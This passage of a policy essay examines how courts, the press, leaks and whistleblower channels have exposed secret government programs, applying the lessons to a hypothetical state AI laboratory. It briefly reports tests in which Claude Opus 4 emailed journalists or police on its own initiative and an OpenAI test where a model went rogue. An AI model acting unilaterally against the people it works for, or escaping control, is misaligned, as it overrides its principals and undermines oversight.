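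In 2000 Judith Loether, who was a baby when her father died in the crash, found the declassified report for sale online. It described an engine fire and a failure to install heat shields that Air Force orders required, but gave no details of the secret equipment. The families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case in 2003, and it declined. They then sued for fraud on the court, a narrow ground for undoing an old judgment. An appeals court ruled against them in 2005, finding that the Air Force's statements in the original case could be read as truthful. The court thought that even a report without such details might have revealed something to an enemy about how the B-29 worked.

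That is possible, since judges are often poorly placed to know what a foreign intelligence service could infer from a small detail. No memo from the crash shows the motive as plainly as the 1947 plutonium papers do. Because no judge read the report in 1953, no outsider could tell then whether the Air Force was protecting secrets about its equipment or shielding itself from blame.

Courts have since dismissed whole cases because of the privilege. Five men who said the CIA had arranged their abduction and torture sued a Boeing subsidiary, which they accused of planning the flights. The government intervened to claim the privilege, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the suit. The privilege could protect a private AI company working on a secret program in the same way. It can also cover information that is already public. In 2022 the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm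 that the CIA had run a prison in Poland, although journalists and a European court had already described it.

Congress could change the rules, and Fisher told senators in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege* that it was the right branch to do so. He praised a bill from Senators Edward Kennedy and Arlen Specter, but it never became law. Britain has moved further. In 1942 its highest court accepted the navy's refusal to disclose submarine plans to families of men who had drowned in HMS *Thetis*, a ruling that Vinson cited. In 1968 the same court decided that judges could inspect such documents and weigh the need for them. Since 2013, British civil courts have also been able to consider secret evidence in closed hearings. A security-cleared lawyer represents the excluded party, but usually cannot discuss the evidence with that party after seeing it.

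### Evidence the government distorted

More than 4,000 sheep and lambs belonging to ranchers near Cedar City, Utah, died in the spring of 1953, after the Atomic Energy Commission had set off a series of nuclear explosions upwind in Nevada. In *Bulloch v. United States*, the ranchers got their evidence from the government, and a judge later decided that it had been misleading. Government experts testified that the radiation had been too weak to kill the animals and pointed to other causes, such as poor nutrition. Judge A. Sherman Christensen believed them and ruled against the ranchers in 1956.

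Congressional investigators made many of the government's papers public in 1979 and 1980. The ranchers learned that veterinarians who had examined the sheep for the government had at first suspected radiation, and that officials had pressed them to change their minds. The ranchers went back to the same judge, Christensen, who ruled in 1982 that the government had committed a fraud on his court by withholding information, giving deceptive answers and putting improper pressure on witnesses. He threw out his own judgment and ordered a new trial.

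The appeals court reversed him in 1983, and its full bench upheld the reversal two years later. The judges took fraud on the court to mean corruption of the court itself, such as bribing a judge, and not false or incomplete evidence from one side. They also thought the ranchers' lawyers could have uncovered more of the story at the first trial. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 1986, so the new trial never took place.

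The appeals judges had a reason to be strict, because no judgment would ever be final if the loser could reopen it whenever new papers turned up. The ordinary remedy for false evidence is cross-examination, but that works much less well against a secret program, because its officials hold the documents a lawyer would need. In a case about a state AI system, the judge would probably depend on the project's own tests and on its own staff to explain them.

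### Proven harm and an immune state

People downwind of the Nevada tests blamed them for cancers as well as dead sheep, and nearly 1,200 joined *Allen v. United States*. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of their claims as samples in the autumn of 1982 and found for ten of them in 1984. He ruled that the government had been negligent because it had not measured the fallout properly or told residents about the danger and the simple precautions they could take.

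In 1987 an appeals court reversed all ten awards. The Tort Claims Act does not let people sue over a "discretionary function", meaning a decision that involves a judgment about policy, even when officials abuse their discretion. The court held that the Commission's choices about monitoring and warnings were discretionary functions. Any remedy would have to come from Congress. One of the judges, Monroe McKay, agreed with the result but complained that the old rule that the king can do no wrong still applied in all but trivial matters.

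The exception exists to stop judges from making policy through damages awards. In practice, it protects senior officials' considered decisions more than junior officials' careless mistakes. The United States can be liable when a government driver carelessly runs somebody over, but probably not when a commission decides how much to tell a town about fallout. A decision to release an AI model despite bad test results would more closely resemble the commission's decision.

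Congress did provide a remedy. In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, it apologized to the victims and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties during the tests and later developed one of a list of diseases. They did not have to prove that fallout had caused their illness, which would have been very hard in any individual case. Test site workers and uranium miners could receive more. The program had paid about $2.6 billion when it lapsed in June 2024.

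Congress revived the law in July 2025, raised the payment to downwinders to $100,000, and included people in New Mexico for the first time, eighty years after the first atomic bomb test there exposed some of them. The *Allen* trial probably helped bring about the original law, because it put a great deal of evidence on the public record. But the United States had stopped testing in the atmosphere long before the trial, in 1963, because of a treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain.

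British veterans of the nuclear tests of the 1950s did worse in court. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that nine sample claims had come too late. The majority held that the time limit had been running because the men had believed for years that radiation had made them ill, even though they lacked the scientific evidence to prove it.

### Who may ask a court to stop a program

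All of these plaintiffs wanted money for harm that had already happened. A person who wants a federal court to stop a program must first have standing. This means showing an actual or imminent injury to themselves that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. Disapproving of the program is not enough, even if the program is illegal.

In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling and other plaintiffs asked a court in Washington to halt nuclear testing because of the fallout. They lost, and lost again on appeal in 1960, partly because they had not shown that fallout threatened them differently from anyone else. Courts have since become more willing to hear cases about widely shared harms, if the harm is concrete. A plaintiff would still have difficulty presenting a small chance of catastrophe for everyone as an imminent personal injury.

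Secrecy makes standing harder to prove. In 2008 Congress gave the government broader power to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, and Amnesty International USA and other groups sued the same day. The plaintiffs included lawyers and journalists who regularly spoke with the sort of people the government was likely to target. Some had begun flying overseas to meet their contacts in person.

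The Supreme Court dismissed their case, *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, by five votes to four in 2013. A future injury had to be "certainly impending", the majority held, and this one depended on a chain of guesses:

- The government would target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
- It would use the new law to do so, rather than some other power.
- The secret court that supervises the surveillance would approve its procedures.
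- The interception would succeed.
- The plaintiffs would be on the intercepted calls or messages.

The cost of the flights did not count as an injury, because the plaintiffs had chosen to pay for them out of a fear they could not substantiate. Only the government knew whether it was listening to the plaintiffs, and it did not have to disclose this.

The majority denied that this put the law beyond review. The government had assured the justices that it would tell criminal defendants when it used evidence from this surveillance, and a defendant could then challenge the surveillance. But prosecutors had not been telling defendants. The Justice Department changed its practice later in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks drew attention to the surveillance. The leaks also gave other plaintiffs the proof of standing they needed to challenge the bulk collection of phone records.

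Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court set up in 2000, can hear complaints from people who only suspect that an intelligence agency has spied on them, and it can examine the agency's files in secret. In 2015 it held that the rules for British use of data from American mass surveillance had been unlawful until the government published more about them. That was its first ruling against the intelligence agencies, and it too followed the Snowden leaks.

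### A company that went to court

Anthropic got its first court order against the government 17 days after it sued. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted the company to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the limits. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

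The Pentagon relied on two laws, so on March 9 Anthropic filed two cases. One went to a federal trial court in California. The other went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave that court sole authority over challenges under the second law, a 2018 act on supply chain security.

| Date in 2026 | Days after filing | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
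| March 26 | 17 | California | Blocked the president's order and the first label for the time being |
| April 8 | 30 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the second label, but sped up the case |
| August 27 | 171 | California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | 200 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second label, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, looked closely at the government's reasons. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticizing the government, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic saw the documents behind the label only after it sued. The main one was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, written after Hegseth announced the decision. On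 March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal label, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The company produced evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government had nothing to rebut this. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a later version. Lin could test the security claim because, unlike the justices in *Reynolds*, she saw the record behind it. The government appealed her March order but did not ask for an emergency suspension, and it obeyed the order for the five months until her final ruling.

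The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. In its April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they decided that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

In September, two of the three judges upheld the label. They read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In their view, this included Anthropic because it shapes each new version of Claude through training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk Congress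 had in mind, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

The two results can stand together because the law in the California case is narrower, covering an "adversary" who may "sabotage" a system. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the president's order to the rest of the government has no effect on the agencies that Lin's ruling covers. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear its case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks they will probably agree, because the full court has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

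These cases are good evidence that American courts can act within weeks in a dispute about AI and national security, and that the executive will obey at least some of their orders. But Anthropic had advantages that the plutonium patients and the ranchers lacked. The president announced the harm on social media, and the company had a signed letter confirming the label. It stood to lose billions of dollars, so it could easily show an injury. It understood the technology better than the officials who accused it. It asked the court to cancel a decision rather than award damages, so the immunity that defeated the downwinders did not apply.

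Neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

### If the laboratory belonged to the state

The owners of a private AI company could challenge its nationalization in court. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days after the seizure. But owners who had agreed to sell, or whose company Congress had taken over by law with fair compensation, would have few grounds to sue.

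A nationalized laboratory could hardly sue the government as Anthropic did. A federal agency does not normally take the president to court, because both belong to the executive branch. If the director of a state laboratory refused to let the military use a model for mass surveillance, the president could usually replace the director.

The scientists would have weaker rights than they have at a private company. Lin wrote in her ruling that the government may restrict its employees' speech in ways that would be unconstitutional for the general public. She refused to apply that more lenient standard to the measures against Anthropic because the government had used its sovereign power to punish the company, rather than merely managing a contract. An employee who objected might also lose a security clearance, and with it the job. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the board that hears federal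 employees' appeals could not review the reasons for a clearance decision. Under a rule from 1950, soldiers assigned to the project could not sue the government for injuries connected with their service.

Other companies might still have a case. A chip supplier or cloud provider could challenge an unlawful penalty, much as Anthropic did, and a rival that lost a contract could protest. These firms would know about their own dealings with the project but perhaps very little about what it was building. Because they would be suing over their business, a court could rule for them without stopping a dangerous experiment.

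Neighbors could try suing under environmental law, since a large data center uses a lot of land, water and electricity. Residents of Hawaii once sued the Navy for failing to study the environmental effects of storing nuclear weapons at a base there. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that because the Navy's plans were secret, no court could decide whether it had followed the law.

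Anyone else who sued would have to show that the program had injured them personally. A citizen whose messages had been used to train the state's model would have such an injury, but she would first have to find out about the training, and the people who could tell her would have signed nondisclosure agreements. A scientist at the laboratory who shared Anthropic's objection to surveillance could raise it in a memo to the director, but the memo would probably be classified.

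## Whether the press and leaks expose secret programs

Newspapers can expose a secret program without winning a vote or proving an injury, but only if someone who knows about the program talks to them and an editor publishes the story. People who expect a large AGI project to leak mostly argue that thousands of people are very unlikely to all keep quiet. Some Manhattan Project workers did talk, but the public still didn't learn about the atomic bomb until the United States had used it.

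### Careless talk about the atomic bomb

The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* describes the Manhattan Project's official history. According to that history, from September 1943 the project's security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information and handled about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidents. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached that God's power was greater than even the enormous energy in tiny amounts of uranium 235. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless.

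Officers usually reprimanded employees who talked, mentioned the Espionage Act and warned them not to do it again. According to the official history, employees kept the secret more out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers than out of fear of punishment. Most workers also had little to reveal, because they did not know what they were helping to build.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence details of the atomic bomb's design, while American voters learned about the bomb from President Truman after the attack on Hiroshima. An AGI project could also leak to foreign governments but not to voters, because foreign intelligence services look for secrets and have no reason to publish them.

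At least one reporter learned that congressional leaders had hidden money for the atomic bomb in the 1944 budget. Speaker Rayburn saw one of the few members who knew about it talking to the reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter never did. Catie Edmondson told Statecraft that congressional staff doubt this could happen now, because a member or a reporter would want the attention. She was less sure than they were. The reporter had only one source, and he learned of the money in wartime, when the government censored the press far more than it does today.

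### A story held past an election

The *New York Times* held back a major story about a secret program, even under peacetime conditions at home and with no censor to stop it. In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. This was the program Senator Rockefeller objected to in his handwritten letter. In 2004, Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who had come across signs of it, called the *Times* from a pay phone. Like the Justice Department lawyers in Pozen's later example, Tamm had a job that made him more likely than an intelligence officer to object.

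James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of the New York Times had drafted a story on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping before the presidential election of November 2004. Officials told the paper's editors that the story would help terrorists avoid surveillance and that everyone involved was satisfied the program was legal, although senior Justice Department officials had threatened to resign over part of it that March. The executive editor, Bill Keller, decided to wait, and Bush won a second term.

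In December 2005, Bush invited Keller and the publisher of the *Times* to the Oval Office and asked them not to print the story. The paper published it on December 16. Keller explained that, while the paper was holding the story, its reporters had learned of serious doubts inside the government about the program's legality. Risen was also about to reveal the program in a book. The paper disclosed in the article that it had waited a year, but Keller did not confirm until August 2006 that the delay had started before the 2004 election.

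Like the judges in *Reynolds*, the editors had to weigh a claim about national security when most of the people who could tell them whether it was true worked for the government. Their caution kept voters from judging Bush on the program in 2004, and voters had no later chance because he could not run for a third term.

### When the government asks a court to stop a story

American officials have had much less success when they have asked judges to block a story. In June 1971, the *New York Times* began printing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a secret 7,000-page history of American decisions in Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the study, copied it and gave it to the paper after failing to persuade senators to release it. On June 15, a judge ordered the *Times* to stop. Other newspapers then obtained copies and started printing extracts. On June 30, the Supreme Court ruled six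 to three that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance.

The ruling left the government other options. Two of the six justices in the majority suggested that the government might be able to prosecute newspapers after publication. Prosecutors did charge Ellsberg, though a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct, including a break-in at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. The Pentagon Papers were also a history, so it was hard to argue that printing them would cause an immediate disaster.

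The government had a stronger argument against *The Progressive*, a small magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. In March 1979, a federal judge blocked the article, partly because wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. The order lasted about six months, until a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter with similar information and the government dropped the case.

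The government won the *Progressive* case in court, and its attempt at censorship failed only because someone else published the information. The government relied on a law that treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. No such law covers AI, although a judge might find an article on how to build a biological weapon with a stolen AI model just as alarming.

British judges have been more willing to stop newspapers from publishing. In 1986, the government obtained orders against the *Guardian* and the *Observer* over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired intelligence officer, Peter Wright. Britain's highest court did not side with the newspapers until October 1988, more than a year after the book had gone on sale in the United States.

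### Pressure on reporters and their sources

It is hard to stop an American newspaper from publishing a document it already has, so officials have more to gain from keeping documents out of its hands. In October 2025, the Pentagon announced that it could treat reporters as security risks and revoke their passes if they asked unauthorized staff for classified information, or in some cases for unclassified information. Singh (2026) reported in *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for journalists* that only one of the 56 news outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to acknowledge the policy. Reporters who did not sign gave up their passes.

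The *New York Times* sued. Judge Paul Friedman blocked some of the restrictions in March 2026, and the Pentagon replaced them with new ones. In April he found that the Pentagon was defying his order. He then halted a rule requiring reporters to have an escort inside the building because he thought it probably violated the freedom of the press, according to AP's *Court deals blow to Trump administration in Pentagon press fight* (2026). In July an appeals court voted two to one to restore the escort rule while the case continued, according to CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* (2026).

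Leak inquiries probably do more to protect deep secrets than revoking Pentagon press passes does. A reporter without a pass can still call people at home, and few officials would discuss a special access program in a Pentagon corridor. In April 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi ended a policy that had mostly barred prosecutors from seizing reporters' records to find their sources. In January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her phone and computers. They were investigating a government contractor accused of taking classified documents. More than a thousand federal employees had contacted Natanson over the previous year about other matters, so the search could frighten many people who had leaked nothing secret. A judge soon ordered the government not to examine the devices, and later decided that the court would search them itself.

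### A formula for how long a secret lasts

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how quickly a secret should come out. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, mainly wanted to show that some conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would need too many people to stay hidden. The same method applies to a real secret program:

1. Suppose that N people know the secret and each has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose.
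2. The chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − p)^N.
3. Grimes treats this number as a steady rate of exposure. The chance that the secret is out after t years is then 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

Grimes estimated p from three scandals. The first was PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched the progress of syphilis in Black men and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure. In the third, FBI laboratory staff gave misleading forensic evidence. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved the formula for p.

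| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest value, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. The next table applies the lowest and highest values to a small team of 300, a large laboratory of 5,000, and a workforce of 130,000, roughly the Manhattan Project's peak.

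| People who know | Chance of exposure within 1 year | Within 10 years | Time until exposure is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.1% to 7% | 1% to 51% | 10 to 565 years |
| 5,000 | 2% to 51% | 18% to 99.9% | 1 to 34 years |
| 130,000 | 34% to 63% | 98% to over 99.9% | 8 to 20 months |

For the small team, the range is too wide to be very useful. The estimates of p are also doubtful. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that all three secrets came out. Nobody can count the secrets that never did, and leaving them out makes p too high. Grimes concedes this might bias the result, but thinks other cautious choices more than offset it.

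One of those choices was to count whole institutions. The PRISM row counts the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. If only 1,000 knew, p would be thirty times higher. The lowest value is therefore closer to a leak rate per employee than per person who knows the secret, so the table's 565 years is not a believable forecast for 300 people who all know it.

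Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these secrets had not been conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, reported fraud at the FBI laboratory that he had taken no part in. Hagen accepts the objection only in part, since all three whistleblowers worked inside the institutions involved. This suggests that the potential whistleblowers in an AGI project include people close enough to notice something wrong, as well as those who approved it.

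The mathematics has problems too. Soon after publication, a reader called the chosen values "completely unsupportable" in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), and others criticized the equations. In the original version, the chance that the secret had come out could fall over time as conspirators died, which is impossible because exposure can't be undone. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction*, which leaves the results for a constant number of people unchanged.

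Step 3 also mistakenly treats a yearly probability as a rate. Because a probability, unlike a rate, cannot exceed 1, the calculated chance of exposure in the first year never passes 63 percent, even if the whole country knows the secret. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) counts in weeks instead. With weekly steps and the highest p, a secret known to 130,000 people would probably last about a week and a half, rather than eight months. Using weekly steps barely changes the results for a secret known to 300 people.

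If all the Manhattan Project's workers had known about the bomb, Grimes's formula would give at least a 71 percent chance of exposure within three years. The bomb stayed hidden from the public, most likely because so few of them knew. The project also undermines the assumption that any leak is enough to expose a secret. Its 1,500 leak cases work out at very roughly one a year for every 200 workers, about a thousand times Grimes's lowest value for p, yet none revealed the bomb to the public. Similarly, doctors in the Tuskegee study published their findings in medical journals for decades before a whistleblower, Peter Buxtun, got a reporter interested in 1972.

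Exposure may also come too late to matter. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed. The wiretapping program came out after about four years, which is fairly quick by the standards of Grimes's model but still a year after the election.

### When AI systems do the work

Even with these flaws, the formula is probably right that a secret lasts longer when fewer people know it. If AI systems took over most of the programming, testing and data analysis in a secret laboratory, the number of people who knew its secrets might fall from 5,000 to 300. The time until the chance of exposure reaches 50% would then rise from one year to ten with the highest value of p, and from 34 years to 565 with the lowest.

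Managers would probably keep senior staff with a long commitment to the project and let go of junior engineers and contractors like Snowden. Pozen's scale measures how many people know a secret and what sorts of people they are, and by both measures these cuts would make the project's secrets deeper. Managers could also use AI to search staff messages for signs of a leak.

On the other hand, each of the 300 would probably see more of the project than a programmer on a team of thousands, and one person can now copy a huge number of files. The AI systems might also leak information themselves. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists or law enforcement when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing and had instructions to act boldly. But a secret project could keep its models off outside networks and train them not to leak. Unlike an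 employee, a model on a sealed network can't quit and tell a lawyer about an order it objects to.

### What AI company staff said in 2026

In September and October 2026, employees of two leading AI companies criticized their employers in ways that would be risky inside a classified program. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a post on X saying that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing toward AI that could improve itself. Stanciuc (2026) reported this in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

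Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems safe and controllable and was not resigning, publicly agreed the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later and explained why in *The Atlantic*. Robinson had led the writing of the company's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major releases, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. In the essay, Robinson argued that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that this was becoming too dangerous. One example was a test in which OpenAI failed to stop its own AI from going rogue, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Robinson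 wanted AI companies to copy the backup systems and slow planning of nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers. A week later, Robinson called the company's culture "broken" in a national radio interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

Employees of private companies are not completely free to speak. OpenAI parted with three safety researchers around the same time, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI executive, objected that the public could not judge this without knowing what kind of information was involved, 爱范儿 reported. Until 2024, OpenAI also pressed departing staff to promise never to criticize it, threatening to cancel shares they had already earned. It stopped after the press found out. A company can fire or sue an employee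 who says too much, but it cannot make criticism a crime.

### What a cleared employee could have said

An employee of a classified project would need government reviewers to clear the same criticism before publishing it. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a lifelong agreement to submit anything they write about the work for review before showing it to anyone without clearance. Agencies promise an answer within 30 working days, though reviews of books have taken much longer. Reviewers may remove only classified information, and authors can challenge their decisions in court, but judges usually defer to the agency.

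An author who skips the review can lose the book's earnings even if the text contains no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still ordered Snepp to hand over all the money he had earned from it. Someone who reveals secrets can face up to ten years in prison on each count under the Espionage Act, and American courts do not accept the defense that the public benefited from knowing.

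If bound by a security clearance, Coxon could probably still have published the general complaint that the government was not acting responsibly, as long as the government had acknowledged the project. If it had not, even saying that the project existed could be a crime. Reviewers would most likely have cut Robinson's example of the test that went wrong, which was the most useful part for anyone outside the company. Hubinger's 10 percent is an opinion, but reviewers might object that it drew on classified results, and superiors could find other reasons to remove a serving official who published it.

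The law does give cleared staff ways to report wrongdoing in secret. Under a 1998 law and its later amendments, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to Congress as follows:

1. The employee reports the concern to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside the agency.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible.
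3. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee can still go to the committees, but must first tell the head of the agency and follow instructions on how to contact them securely.

This process worked, with some difficulty, in 2019. An intelligence officer complained on August 12 that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. The inspector general then told the committees that a complaint existed, without describing it. They demanded it and received it on September 25. If the inspector general had not told them, they might not have known about the complaint.

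The definition of an urgent concern covers serious abuses, lawbreaking and false statements to Congress, but excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An engineer who found that managers had hidden a failed safety test from Congress would have a strong case. Coxon's complaint, that the whole project was too dangerous to pursue at this speed, looks much more like a policy disagreement. Staff of a Pentagon project outside the intelligence agencies would follow somewhat different rules, but they too could take classified evidence to an inspector general.

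The law bars agencies from punishing people for using these channels, including by revoking their security clearances. An intelligence employee who suffers retaliation can eventually ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy, and the employee generally cannot sue. California passed a law in 2025 to protect some AI company staff who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, but state law would probably not bind a federal laboratory.

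Even a complaint that reached Congress would go to a few members who could not lawfully repeat it in a television interview. Rockefeller knew about the wiretapping program for more than two years before the *Times* reported it.

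## How accountability has returned and how long it took

President Bush admitted to the warrantless wiretapping the day after the *New York Times* exposed it, but he did not bring it under a court's supervision for another thirteen months. Congress legalized much of it in 2008, and prosecutors never charged anyone for running it. People who say that democracies hold secret programs to account in the end could mean any of several things, which may happen decades apart:

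1. Exposure: outsiders learn of the practice.
2. Admission: the government confirms it.
3. Order to stop: someone with authority ends it.
4. New rule: a law or regulation forbids officials to start again.
5. Compensation: the victims get money or another remedy.
6. Punishment: those responsible lose a criminal case, a job or an election.

Some of these stages may never happen, and their sequence can vary. The order to stop copying the telegrams, for example, came before the public knew about the copying.

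### Telegrams, 1945 to 1975

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international telegram. When the war ended, the Army wanted to keep reading those of foreign governments. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes how two Army representatives went to New York in August 1945 to ask three telegraph companies for copies. ITT refused. Western Union agreed, so the representatives went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. The companies' lawyers advised against taking part, but the executives were willing to ignore that advice if the attorney general would protect the companies.

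In 1948 Defense Secretary James Forrestal tried to change the law to allow the arrangement, code-named SHAMROCK. The chairmen of the House and Senate judiciary committees heard about the problem in confidence, and the Senate committee approved an amendment behind closed doors. But some members disagreed, and Forrestal's representative did not want a debate on the Senate floor, so the amendment went no further. The Army, and later the NSA, went on copying telegrams without it for another 27 years.

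In the early 1960s the companies began to store their messages on magnetic tape, which NSA computers could search. The agency could then pick out the telegrams of Americans on its "watch list" of names from the FBI, the CIA and other agencies. From 1967 the list included civil rights activists and opponents of the Vietnam War. In SHAMROCK's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies never asked which messages the agency was looking at, and they apparently thought it looked only at foreign ones.

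The watch list ended first, in 1973. The Justice Department had discovered it while preparing a criminal case, when it asked the intelligence agencies whether they had listened to the people involved. Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA that the list was of "questionable legality". SHAMROCK lasted until May 15, 1975, when Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ordered the NSA to stop. The agency said the program ended because the telegrams were no longer a valuable source and the risk of exposure had grown.

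The risk had grown because the Church Committee, which the Senate had set up that January under Frank Church, was investigating the intelligence agencies. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider recalls how little Congress knew when he joined the committee's staff. Congressional researchers could give him only a one-paragraph description of the NSA and an inaccurate magazine article. The two Senate committees that funded the agency each had one staff member cleared to deal with it, and neither staffer knew of any abuses. In May, Snider's team obtained the CIA's roughly 800-page collection of its own past misdeeds, which happened to mention a New York office where the NSA copied telegrams.

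The NSA stalled until newspapers published parts of the story in July and August 1975. The Ford administration then opposed a full public account, mainly to protect the companies, according to a White House paper from the Ford Library (1975). As with the plutonium injections, officials wanted secrecy partly to prevent lawsuits. The committee voted to publish anyway, and Church read its report aloud on November 6. The witness table was empty because the administration had refused to send anyone. More than twenty years later, Snider knew of no other case in which a congressional committee had overruled a president in this way.

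The committee also learned not to rely on an agency's word that it had stopped an operation. In the summer of 1975 the NSA claimed to have shut down its questionable operations a year and a half earlier. But James Bamford, a naval reservist, had heard operators at a base in Puerto Rico listening to Americans in October 1974. He recalls in The Intercept's *The NSA and Me* (2014) that he told the committee, and that its staff then made a surprise visit and found the eavesdropping still going on.

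Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in October 1978. The act required officials to get a warrant from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes, and it made unauthorized surveillance a crime. The court meets in secret and normally hears only from the government.

The victims received no remedy. Antiwar protesters sued the NSA and other agencies, but in 1978 an appeals court upheld the government's claim of state secrets privilege, which left the plaintiffs unable to prove that the NSA had intercepted their messages.

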